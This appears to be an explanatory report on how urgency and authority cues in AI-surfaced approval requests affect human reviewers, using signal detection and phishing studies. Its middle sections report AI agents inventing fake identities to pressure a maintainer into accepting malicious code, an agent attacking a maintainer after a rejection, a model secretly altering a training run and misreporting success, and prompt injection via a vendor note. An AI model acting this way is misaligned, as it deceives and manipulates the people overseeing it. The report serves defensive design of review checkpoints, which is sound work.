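# Manufactured urgency and human approval of AI requests: what it does to reviewers and how to design review that resists it

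## What an approval checkpoint does and how to score it

An approval checkpoint is a point where an AI system must stop until a person approves or denies an action it proposes. Companies put checkpoints before actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Suppose an AI assistant that handles a company's invoices asks a finance clerk at 4:20 pm to release $48,000 to a supplier, and adds "before 5 pm, the CFO is waiting". The clerk is the reviewer, the person who approves or denies the request. (An AI model doing the same job is an automated reviewer.) "Before 5 pm" is an urgency cue, wording or display that presses the reviewer to decide soon. "The CFO is waiting" is an authority cue, which signals that a powerful or expert party wants the action or has approved it.

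Whoever builds or audits the checkpoint needs to know whether that line makes the clerk more likely to release a payment that should have been held. No published experiment seems to have counted human approvals while varying the urgency wording in requests from an AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on phishing emails, deadlines and repeated alerts. To apply it, an auditor first needs a way to measure how well a checkpoint works.

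AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for companies building agents on Amazon's cloud platform, describes a typical arrangement. Software first sorts the proposed action by risk. If the action needs a person's approval, the workflow pauses before anything runs, and an approval application shows the reviewer the action and its context: the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences. The reviewer has to answer within a time window set by the operator. If nobody answers, the request goes to someone else or the system falls back to a safe default, which normally means blocking the action. With that default, a harmful action sent for review runs only if someone approves it, which is why pressure on the reviewer matters so much.

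The clerk also sees everything through the assistant, so the payment is an AI-surfaced request: one that reaches the reviewer through an AI system, whether the system wrote, summarised or ranked it. The clerk may not know whether the 5 pm deadline came from the CFO, the supplier's email or the assistant.

Having a person in that position guarantees little. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user often has to oversee it as well, judging each step as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's plan and earlier actions. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise warned that simply adding a human to a decision process does not improve its outcomes.

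### A deadline, a claim about one, and a shortage of time

"Before 5 pm" can refer to three things that discussions of urgency often confuse. The first is a real deadline, such as the bank's 5 pm cutoff for processing transfers, which exists whether or not anyone mentions it. The second is the request's claim that a deadline exists, which may be true or false. The third is the clerk having less time than the decision needs, which is what "time pressure" means in later chapters.

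Any of these can occur without the others. If the request arrives at nine in the morning and the bank's cutoff is real, the clerk has a deadline and a true claim about it, but plenty of time. If the clerk has sixty requests to clear before catching a train, time is short even though no request mentions it. If the bank has no cutoff, the line is manufactured urgency, an urgency cue with no real deadline behind it. The term also covers cues that overstate the consequences of waiting. For example, the 5 pm cutoff may be real, but if the supplier's terms allow payment until Friday, missing it does no harm.

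Researchers on decision making draw similar distinctions. In *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello distinguish deadlines from the perception of time pressure and compare several models of how that perception arises. For *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, Maule and Summers (2016) surveyed 220 experienced professionals, most of them managers. They asked how far the available time fell short of what a recent decision had needed and, separately, how pressured the person had felt. A claim about time may also impair decisions by itself. In *Perceived Time Pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, people told beforehand that the allotted time was usually too short did significantly worse on a gambling game than people told it was usually enough. A gambling game is very different from a payment queue, but the result is a good reason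 to record a request's claims about time separately from how much time the reviewer has.

The urgency cue and the authority cue also need separate records. The Phish Scale is a method from NIST, the US standards agency, for rating how hard a phishing email is to spot. According to Infosec Institute's *The Phish Scale*, its cue list puts "sense of urgency" under language and content, and posing as a supervisor or authority figure under common tactics. The clerk would also check the two cues differently, looking up the bank's cutoff to check the urgency and calling the CFO to check the authority.

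### Two approval rates

Scoring a checkpoint starts with two rates. The unsafe approval rate is the share of requests that should be denied but that the reviewer approves. The legitimate approval rate is the share of requests that should be approved that the reviewer does approve.

Both depend on knowing which requests should have been approved and which refused, and a request's appearance isn't enough to determine that. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Midway, hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the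 request is unsafe because sending the file would break the user's original restriction. The tester therefore has to determine the right answer for each test request from the user's instructions and the facts of the case, and should write it down before any reviewer sees the request.

A checkpoint should be scored on both rates together. A clerk who denies every request has an unsafe approval rate of 0% but pays no suppliers, while a clerk who approves every request has a legitimate approval rate of 100% but also pays all the fraudulent requests. Hossain and colleagues pair the two rates because a new screen can cut unsafe approvals just by making people reject everything. In their study, unsafe approvals fell from 55% with the barest prompt to 24% with the fullest one, while legitimate approvals fell from 92% to 86%.

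At most checkpoints, it would be a mistake to combine the share of unsafe requests caught and the share of safe requests wrongly blocked into one accuracy figure. Unsafe requests are rare, so a clerk who approves everything can score higher than a careful one. Suppose 10 requests in every 1,000 are unsafe. A clerk who approves everything is right 99% of the time. A careful clerk who catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 99 of the 990 safe ones is right only about 90% of the time.

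Giving safe and unsafe cases equal weight removes that distortion, but the combined score still doesn't show which kind of error is more common. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared language models on a test of when to use a software tool. Two small models had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time, including many times when it shouldn't have. To improve, the first model would have to use the tool more often and the second less often.

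### Sensitivity and the denial threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard way to distinguish these behaviours. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces it to nineteenth-century work on how people judge weights, and it is now used in fields from memory research to medical diagnosis. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI.

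The theory assumes that each request arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who denies it when the suspicion passes a threshold. Unsafe requests arouse more suspicion on average, but the two kinds overlap, because an honest supplier who has just changed banks can look alarming and a good forgery can look routine. Two quantities describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion aroused by safe requests and by unsafe ones, in standard deviations. The denial threshold, written c, is measured from the midpoint between those two averages.

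Both come from two observed rates. Count the denial of an unsafe request as a hit and the denial of a safe request as a false alarm. The hit rate is then 100% minus the unsafe approval rate, and the false alarm rate is 100% minus the legitimate approval rate. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In Excel it is NORM.S.INV. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell safe requests from unsafe ones. The reviewer leans towards approving if c is positive and towards denying if it is negative.

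Suppose a hypothetical reviewer denies 80% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones when the requests contain no urgency. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and c is −½ × (0.84 − 1.28), or about 0.22.

Rearranging the formulas gives z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c and z(false alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c. If urgency cues only raise the threshold, to 0.9, the z-scores are 1.06 − 0.90 = 0.16 for hits and −1.06 − 0.90 = −1.96 for false alarms, which correspond to rates of about 56% and 2.5%. If urgency cues instead leave the threshold unchanged and cut sensitivity to 1.0, the z-scores are 0.28 and −0.72, and the rates are about 61% and 24%.

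| Reviewer | d′ | c | Unsafe requests denied | Safe requests denied | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No urgency | 2.12 | 0.22 | 80% | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Higher threshold | 2.12 | 0.90 | 56% | 2.5% | 44% | 97.5% |
| Lower sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.22 | 61% | 24% | 39% | 76% |

Unsafe approvals roughly double in both cases, so that number alone would hardly separate them. In a test with 25 unsafe requests, the difference between 56% and 61% is about one request. The two cases differ much more on safe requests. The reviewer with the higher threshold approves nearly all of them, while the reviewer with lower sensitivity blocks about one in four. A test made up only of unsafe requests would miss this difference, which identifies the cause.

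The right fix depends on the cause. If the threshold has risen, the clerk spots trouble as well as ever but needs more evidence before saying no, so training in how to spot a forged invoice would do little. Wixted notes that instructions and incentives can move a threshold, so a written rule might lower it, such as one that requires denying any change of bank details until somebody has phoned the supplier. If sensitivity has fallen, the clerk is worse at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and would have to deny about 44% of the safe ones to get back to catching 80% of the unsafe ones through strictness alone. More time, clearer evidence on the screen or a shorter queue would be better things to try.

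Automated reviewers have shown something like the first pattern, but in the opposite direction. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five language models judge recommendations that were either correct or contained a planted error, and varied how elaborate an account of the checking came with each one. When the evidence was not labelled with the option it described, accuracy fell from 0.80 with no account to 0.70 with the most elaborate. Over the same range, d′ rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.68, while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The models had become more inclined to reject, and turned down 60% of the sound work, up from 39%. A manager who saw only the accuracy scores might conclude that the models had got worse at finding errors.

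The best threshold for a checkpoint depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe, raising the threshold from 0.22 to 0.9 prevents about 74 wrongful denials but lets through two to three more unsafe requests. That is a good trade only if an unsafe approval does less than about 32 times as much harm as a wrongful denial. It is a terrible trade if an unsafe approval lets someone steal $48,000 and a wrongful denial leads only to a phone call and a day's delay. A real deadline with a heavy penalty makes it more harmful to deny a safe request, so a reviewer might reasonably become more lenient. Manufactured urgency encourages the same leniency, even though denying the request would do no extra harm.

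### Traps in the arithmetic

The sign of c depends on what counts as a hit. Dong and colleagues count acting when action is warranted as a hit, so a positive c in their paper means the model is cautious. If a checkpoint instead counts denying a request that should be denied as a hit, a positive c means the reviewer is lenient. Switching conventions flips the sign of c but doesn't change d′.

Rates of exactly 0% or 100% break the formulas because z has no finite value there. This often happens when a test contains few unsafe requests. Wixted describes a standard correction that replaces a rate of 1 with (N − 0.5)/N and a rate of 0 with 0.5/N, where N is the number of requests of that kind, so 25 denials out of 25 become 98%. He adds that extreme rates often point to a faulty test, one that was too easy or too short. The correction can also mislead when the numbers of unsafe and safe requests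 are very different. If a clerk approves everything in a test with 25 unsafe and 500 safe requests, the corrected denial rates are 2% and 0.1%, which give a d′ of about 1.0 even though the clerk may not have read a single request. The raw approval counts describe such a reviewer more accurately than d′ does.

The formulas also assume that suspicion varies as much for safe requests as for unsafe ones, which real data often contradict. When reviewers rate their confidence in each decision, Wixted recommends using the area under the ROC curve instead, a more robust measure of how well someone separates safe from unsafe requests across all possible thresholds.

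Finally, a single d′ can mix several influences. *Many phish in the 𝒞*, a paper on modelling how people respond to phishing, argues that existing signal detection models combine the effects of different persuasion tactics in one value. An auditor who tests only the full line, "before 5 pm, the CFO is waiting", would have the same problem. Testing the payment request with neither cue, with the deadline alone, with the mention of the CFO alone, and with both would show which cue is responsible for the effect.

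## Tracing where the urgency in a request comes from

The line on the clerk's screen, "before 5 pm, the CFO is waiting", could have come from several sources. The supplier may have put the deadline in an email that the assistant summarised. The assistant may have added the line itself, because it needs an approval to finish its task. Or the company's treasury team may have entered the bank's cutoff into the payment system months ago. The clerk would read the same words in each case, but they deserve very different amounts of trust, and an auditor would have to fix a different part of the system.

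To trace an urgency claim, an investigator first splits its exact wording into separate claims. The clerk's line explicitly claims that something ends at 5 pm and that the CFO wants the payment, and it implies that waiting until tomorrow would do harm. For each claim, the investigator works backwards through the logs to the earliest record that contains it, which could be an email, a contract, a calendar entry or a setting. If a claim appears nowhere before the assistant's own draft, the investigator records that too.

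The next step is to ask who could have written to that record. Anyone can email the accounts department, but only a few employees can change the bank cutoff in the payment system. The last step is to note what else supports the claim and who could confirm it.

### Content the AI relays, ranks or summarises

Email assistants are the best-documented examples of software passing on somebody else's urgency. Apple tells Mac users that Priority Messages lets them quickly view their "most urgent emails", such as a boarding pass or a same-day dinner invitation. Putting a message in that group therefore signals urgency, whatever the sender wrote.

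Before the public release of Apple Intelligence, several people testing an early version of iOS 18.1 found that it marked phishing emails as a priority, according to Android Authority's *Apple Intelligence is falling for phishing emails* (2024). The site inferred from their reports that the software assessed the text of emails but not the sender's address. The problem continued after testing. Crikey's *Apple's new AI feature rewords scam messages* (2025) describes an iPhone owner whose phone summarised and prioritised a fake notice about filing an Australian tax statement.

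heise's *New AI sorting* describes a case in which software added its own signs of urgency to those in an email. Rafael Zeier, a Swiss technology journalist, received an email offering a refund of 376 francs and urging him to "Act now!" It named no company, and its link led to a strange address. Apple Mail placed it at the top of the "Important" inbox, and Apple Intelligence, a separate set of AI features, also prioritised it. When Zeier opened the message, Apple Mail labelled it "Time-sensitive transaction". Someone who has learned to distrust "Act now!" in an email may not distrust a label from the mail program.

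Summaries can also do damage by removing the signs that distinguish a real message from a fake one. Daswin De Silva, a professor at La Trobe University, told Crikey that this might make people more likely to fall for scams. Suppose the supplier's email to the clerk came from an address with one wrong letter and opened with "Dear customer". The assistant summarizes it as "Supplier payment, $48,000, due before 5 pm". The summary keeps the amount and the deadline but drops the odd address and greeting. It also leaves out the words "the supplier says", so the deadline looks like something the assistant has established.

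In signal detection terms, losing the unusual address should lower the clerk's sensitivity, because safe and unsafe requests look more alike without it. A "priority" label could also raise the clerk's threshold for denial, if the clerk thinks it means the software has checked the message. Both effects are plausible guesses. The Apple reports rest on individual users' experiences and screenshots, which can't show how often the mistake happened or whether the label made anyone click. They also concern software from 2024 and 2025. Apple told the BBC in early 2025 that it would make clear when its software had generated a summary, which would help readers tell where the text came from but wouldn't restore the missing details.

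Another weakness of ranking by text is that software that looks for urgent mail could favour messages with pressure wording, which should count against a message in a spam filter. If a payment queue works that way, a fraudster can move up it by writing "final notice". A builder can avoid this by ranking payments by the due dates in the company's own records.

Outside content can also direct the assistant's behaviour, as in Hossain and colleagues' example of instructions hidden in a vendor's note. If such a note leads the assistant to write an urgent request, the trace should end at the note, even though the assistant wrote every word. The auditor can't rely on the clerk to catch this, since users rarely notice that an assistant has been compromised.

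### Pressure the model writes itself

A model can also put pressure on a reviewer without being asked. The clearest public case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where an agent had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

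In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. The project's maintainer had to approve the change, and so was in effect the reviewer. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code.

Reuters (2026) spoke to Sinan Can Demir, the computer science student in Texas who first raised the alarm. After he posted a public warning, the account that had proposed the change insisted that the change was harmless, and another account, posing as an engineer in Germany, agreed. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He checked his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The maintainer refused the change "for security reasons". AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

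AISI attached several caveats. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, a combination the public doesn't get. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. Anthropic explained that the instructions had ruled out the intended route (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The mistake can't explain every case, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. AISI also couldn't tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

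Experts drew different lessons from the incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute points to the human decisions behind it: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing routes nobody authorised. Mitchell's point is a good reason for a company with an invoice assistant not to treat 10 runs in 122 as a forecast. But AISI never told the agent to deceive anyone, so a company can't assume that pressure on its reviewers always comes from an outsider. AISI acknowledged that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

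Calling this incident manufactured urgency would be a stretch. AISI's public account describes pressure and false identities. The passages of its technical report that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog describe attempts to convince and manipulate people, but don't mention a deadline. The fake engineer was closer to an authority cue, since an apparent expert had cleared the code. Tracing would still have helped, because both accounts that contradicted Demir came from one agent. At the payment checkpoint, "the supplier confirmed it" and "finance is aware" might likewise come from the same email and so count as one source.

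Pressure can also come after a denial. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that happened outside the laboratory. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. An auditor should therefore trace what the agent does after a refusal as well as its original request. If a second request for the same $48,000 is more urgent than the first, there needs to be a new record that justifies the change.

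### How often models press reviewers

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the July incident for AISI, comes fairly close to measuring what an auditor would want to know. It tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, with several runs of each, and recorded how far each model went towards attacking an outside party. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached the stage of influencing a human reviewer in 11 of 200 runs, or about 6%, and created a fake identity in 54. Those figures may be too low, because Opus 4.8 hit its limit on text length before the test was due to end in 153 of the runs.

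Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers couldn't say whether the models had improved or had just recognised the test.

These results count every attempt to influence a reviewer, so they don't show how many of the messages claimed a deadline. They also come from cybersecurity tasks, which differ a lot from paying invoices. A company can get a more relevant number from its own logs. Suppose an auditor samples 400 requests and finds urgency cues in 60. If the cues in 9 of those 60 don't appear in any record from before the assistant's draft, the assistant may have made up the urgency in 15% of the requests that contain it. Repeating the count after each model update would show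 whether the share is rising.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

The agent's reasoning, which AWS's guide would show to the reviewer, can help the clerk understand a request, but it shouldn't count as independent support for a deadline. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation and added to the agent's notes up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With enough of them, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked directly, saying that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications.

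The researchers also asked the model whether the maintainer was real and looked for clearly invalid arguments in its answers. They found many, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded the model for completing tasks. An invoice assistant with the same bias might conclude that a payment is urgent because urgency would get it approved. This is speculation, since the study covered only cybersecurity challenges, but it is a good reason to look for evidence outside the assistant's account.

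The agent's notes need the same caution. An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. In the July incident, Mythos 5's summary described real people with words such as "persona", as if they were part of the simulation. A guess about a deadline could turn into a stated fact in the same way. Early in the task, the assistant might guess that the supplier would probably like the money today, and thirty steps later its notes might contain only "due today". Anyone tracing the claim has to check the supplier's actual message.

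Asking the agent can still be useful if the question is specific. In one simulated case from Lynch and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed an AI training run and then posted a summary reporting success. It disclosed the change only when the project lead asked pointed questions, including whether the summary had left out any local changes. "Which record gives the 5 pm deadline?" is a better question than "Is this urgent?" because the clerk can check the record. If the assistant can't name a record, the clerk should treat the claim as unsupported.

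### Deadlines the operator sets

Some urgency is real and comes from the company itself. Bank cutoffs, contract dates and month-end accounts create deadlines that a reviewer needs to know about. These should be the easiest to trace, because the company controls the systems that record them. A builder can make tracing easier still by having the workflow copy the deadline directly from the payment system into a separate field. Any other deadline in the assistant's text would then need an explanation.

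An internal record isn't automatically trustworthy, however. If the assistant can edit the due date on an invoice, the date may be the assistant's own claim in a more official-looking place. The edit history will show who entered it and when.

The checkpoint also has its own deadline, by which the reviewer must answer. Suppose the clerk has 30 minutes. That limit is real, but the clerk can't tell from it when the supplier needs the money. If the screen shows a countdown next to "$48,000", the clerk could easily mistake the review deadline for the payment deadline.

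Sometimes the shortage of time comes from the company's own scheduling. If an invoice arrived on Monday and the assistant sent it for approval at 4:20 pm on Thursday, the clerk has only 40 minutes before that day's cutoff. The company can spot such delays by logging both when each invoice arrived and when the request reached the reviewer. It can fix them by sending invoices for review in the morning. Training clerks to recognize false urgency would not remove the delay, because the deadline is real.

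### The payment request, traced

Suppose the clerk's request also carries a "Priority" label and a 30-minute countdown, and an auditor traces every claim on the screen. The auditor finds that the 5 pm cutoff is real, but the contract allows payment until Friday. The label adds no evidence, because the ranking software assigned it based on the wording of the same email that demanded payment today. No evidence supports the claim about the CFO.

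| Claim | Who made it | What supports it | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank stops processing transfers at 5 pm | The bank | The bank's timetable, stored in the payment system | The bank or the treasury team |
| The supplier needs the money today | The sender of an email, which the assistant summarised | Only the email; the contract allows payment until Friday | The supplier, through contact details already on file |
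| The CFO is waiting | The assistant | No earlier record | The CFO |
| The request is a priority | The assistant's ranking software | The wording of the same email | The ranking software's administrator, who can explain the label but not vouch for the deadline |
| The clerk has 30 minutes to answer | The operator | The workflow's settings | The workflow's administrator |

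## What urgent and authoritative wording does: phishing and obedience experiments

An auditor who knows that nothing supports "the CFO is waiting" next needs to find out whether the line changes what the clerk does. The most relevant large body of evidence comes from simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its own staff fake scam emails and records who clicks the link, opens the attachment or types in a password. Researchers have used these exercises to compare emails with and without urgency or authority cues. Their results conflict, and most of the studies share a design problem that could explain much of the conflict.

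### Conflicting results from simulated phishing

The largest of these studies, *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace* (Williams, Hinds and Joinson, 2018), analysed nine simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 public-sector staff in the UK. Raters who did not know how many people had clicked scored each email for authority and urgency. Staff were more likely to click when an email contained authority cues. On that evidence, an auditor should worry about the clerk's mention of the CFO at least as much as the 5 pm deadline.

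An earlier field experiment pointed the other way. In *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks*, Wright, Jensen and colleagues (2014) sent more than 2,600 people phishing messages that used different influence techniques. *Breaching the Human Firewall*, by Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues (2015), reports that authority was the least influential technique in that experiment but the most influential in a 2015 field study by Halevi and colleagues. Wright and colleagues also found that people were more vulnerable to techniques that gave them a strong sense of acting by their own choice. A deadline such as "before 5 pm" might therefore make a phishing message less effective, because it takes choice away, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

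The results for urgency are also mixed. De Bona and Paci (2020), in *A real world study on employees' susceptibility to phishing attacks*, compared urgency with authority among 191 employees of an Italian company and found them more vulnerable to urgency. Because the study tested the two cues against each other, we can't tell from that result how either compares with an email that has neither. In *Creative Persuasion*, a 2018 study in which participants wrote phishing emails, an authoritative tone was among the more successful strategies, while deadlines did not predict success.

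The most detailed recent study, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), found no meaningful relationship between urgency or authority in test phishing emails and unsafe actions such as clicking a link. Over 12 months, the researchers sent more than 13,000 emails based on 31 templates to more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of one European holding company, and 5.1% of the emails led to an unsafe action. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation with unsafe actions was 0.070 for appeals to helpfulness, 0.060 for emails that seemed to come from inside the company and 0.046 for personalised emails. A regression that allowed for differences between employees and between months gave consistent results.

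Tóth and colleagues suggest that people have become used to urgent and authoritative messages, and cite De Bona and Paci as observing the same. But De Bona and Paci write in their own summary that urgency made employees more vulnerable. Khadka, Ullah and colleagues (2024) also describe De Bona and Paci's Italian result that way in *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy*. Readers who see a claim that urgency no longer works should check which study it rests on.

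Unsafe actions in the holding company fell over the year, from 8.5% of emails in January to about 4.2% in the last three months. Employees who failed a test had to complete a short course before resuming normal work, and Tóth and colleagues credit this training for the fall. However, they describe no untrained comparison group, so the fall could also reflect a different mix of emails or employees learning to expect tests.

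They also report that about 70% of the people who failed once did not fail again, which is weaker evidence of learning than it sounds. If each employee received ten emails, had the same 5.1% chance of failing each one and learned nothing from failure, about 78% of those who failed would still fail only once. The employees in De Bona and Paci's study thought that this kind of training was effective, but it didn't make them any less susceptible.

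### Thousands of emails, but few templates

In most of these studies, researchers compared different emails rather than versions of the same email with and without a deadline. The cues therefore varied along with everything else about the message, including its topic and whether the recipient had any reason to expect it.

Among the holding company's templates, an urgent email about a "quick approval" succeeded 10.6% of the time, while a non-urgent notice about a Google Drive file pending approval succeeded 1.8% of the time. Urgency could explain the gap, but so could the fact that the quick-approval email was personalised, that it seemed to come from a colleague, or that some employees never use Google Drive for work.

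The result for helpfulness has the same weakness. Only six of the 31 templates appealed to it. The plainest request for help, "Can you assist me with this?", succeeded 0.8% of the time. A notice that someone had mentioned the recipient in Jira, the project-tracking software, succeeded 36% of the time, although fewer than 100 people received it. Those who clicked may have wanted to be helpful, or they may get Jira notices every day and click them out of habit.

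Sending the same few templates to more people doesn't solve this. If a researcher sends each of nine emails to about 7,000 people, they can measure each email's click rate to within about one percentage point, but they still have only nine click rates for studying the effect of authority. Suppose five of the emails use authority and four don't. There are 126 ways to divide nine emails into groups of five and four, so even if all five authority emails had higher click rates than the other four, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of that pattern arising from the emails' other features alone. If one authority email did badly because its topic was dull, the evidence would be much weaker.

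Statisticians have a standard correction for data that come in clusters like this. The effective sample size is the number of emails divided by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of emails sent from each template and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between templates. Tóth and colleagues list the success rate of each template and how many of the 30 employee groups received it, which is enough for a rough estimate. The typical email came from a template sent about 600 times, and ρ is about 0.03. The divisor is therefore about 19, and 13,000 emails carry roughly as much information about cues as 700 independent ones would.

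Tóth and colleagues calculate that they had enough data to detect correlations as small as 0.03. With the correction, the smallest correlation they could reliably detect is about 0.13, which is larger than any they found. Their regression doesn't fix the problem, because it accounted for differences between people and months but not between templates. So their data can't establish that appeals to helpfulness work or rule out a modest effect of urgency.

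*Creative Persuasion* has less of this problem because its participants wrote many different emails instead of working from a short list. But people choose their words to suit their story, so deadlines may still have appeared more often in particular kinds of scam. The cleanest design would use many different messages, each with and without the cue, and assign the versions at random. Employers rarely do this in phishing exercises, but it would be fairly easy at an approval checkpoint, where software controls the text the reviewer sees.

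### When pressure makes a fake easier to spot

Most simulated phishing also records only how people respond to fake emails, so it can't distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a higher denial threshold. Butavicius and colleagues avoided this problem by including genuine emails in a laboratory study.

They showed 121 Australian university students 12 emails and asked whether it was okay to click the link in each. Four emails were genuine, four were generic phishing and four were spear-phishing, meaning phishing tailored to its target. In each group, one email invoked authority, one used scarcity (such as a limited time to respond), one used social proof (the suggestion that other people had already done what the email asked) and one used none of these. Scarcity was the closest thing in the study to an urgency cue. The spear-phishing emails were copies of genuine emails with only the link's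 destination changed.

The students judged 77% of the genuine links safe, 71% of the links in tailored fakes and 37% of those in generic fakes. If "safe" counts as an approval, those rates give a d′ of about 0.19 for tailored fakes and 1.07 for generic ones. The students could hardly distinguish a tailored fake from a genuine email, even though they had been told how to see a link's real destination.

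The cues seemed to have different effects on the two kinds of fake. Butavicius and colleagues measured sensitivity with a score called A′, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Cue in the email | A′ for tailored fakes | A′ for generic fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Scarcity | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Social proof | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| None | 0.59 | 0.67 |

With generic phishing emails, students did better when the email contained a persuasion cue than when it didn't. Butavicius and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to resist such tactics, or that pressure looks out of place in an email with nothing specific to the recipient. With tailored phishing emails, students did no better than chance when the email used authority or scarcity.

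A request from the clerk's assistant is much more like a tailored phishing email than a generic one. It names a supplier the company uses and an invoice the clerk may remember, so a deadline wouldn't look odd. Being good at spotting "act now" emails from strangers may not help an employee much at the checkpoint.

The study is too small to settle the matter. Each score in the table depends on one fake and one genuine email, so the template problem is at its most severe here. Students also rated links in authority emails only slightly safer than links in emails without a cue, and the difference was not statistically significant.

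The paper measures leniency with B″, which is always 0 when people approve fakes and genuine emails at the same rate. Someone who approves 90% of both gets the same score as someone who approves 10% of both. The score of 0 for tailored fakes with authority therefore does not by itself show whether authority made students more lenient. An auditor who wants to know whether a cue has moved the denial threshold should use c, or look at the two approval rates directly.

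Other research suggests that combining cues can backfire. Khadka and colleagues describe a study in which the pairing of authority and scarcity was the most likely to arouse suspicion, in both phishing and legitimate emails. "Before 5 pm, the CFO is waiting" combines much the same cues. If reviewers responded as those participants did, the line would make them deny requests more readily and hold up more legitimate payments. That would hurt the company, but most warnings about urgency describe a very different problem.

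Urgency might also affect what people look at. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2011 survey by Vishwanath and colleagues of students who had received a real phishing email. Students who paid attention to the sender and the grammar were less susceptible, while those who paid attention to the subject line and the urgency cues were more susceptible. Students may not remember accurately what they noticed, and the survey can't show that urgency drew their attention away from the sender. If it did, the remedy would be to make the bank details and the supplier's history hard to miss.

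### What happens when the same cues come back

A reviewer sees similar requests over and over, so it matters whether giving in to a cue once makes it easier to give in again. Hydari and colleagues studied this with records from 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large research university between 2016 and 2020. The records cover 19,341 faculty and staff and 192,840 emails, of which 12.5% drew a click.

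People who had clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. Much of that gap exists because some employees are always more likely to click, perhaps because of their jobs. After adjusting statistically for such differences, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click, together with the training page that followed it, raised the same person's chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

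The effect depended on how similar the two emails were. Hydari and colleagues recorded whether each email used authority, urgency, a financial appeal, curiosity or an internal context. They measured similarity as the number of cues two emails shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. A click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 4.1 points when the emails shared no cues and by 11.1 points when their cues were identical. Both estimates come from the method that gave the 7.1-point figure, which the researchers treat as an upper bound, so the true effects may be smaller.

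People who fell for an urgent email were especially likely to fall for the next email too, while this effect was weaker after an email that used authority. This doesn't mean that urgent emails got more clicks in the first place. People may have recognised their mistake more easily when it involved a fake boss than a fake deadline.

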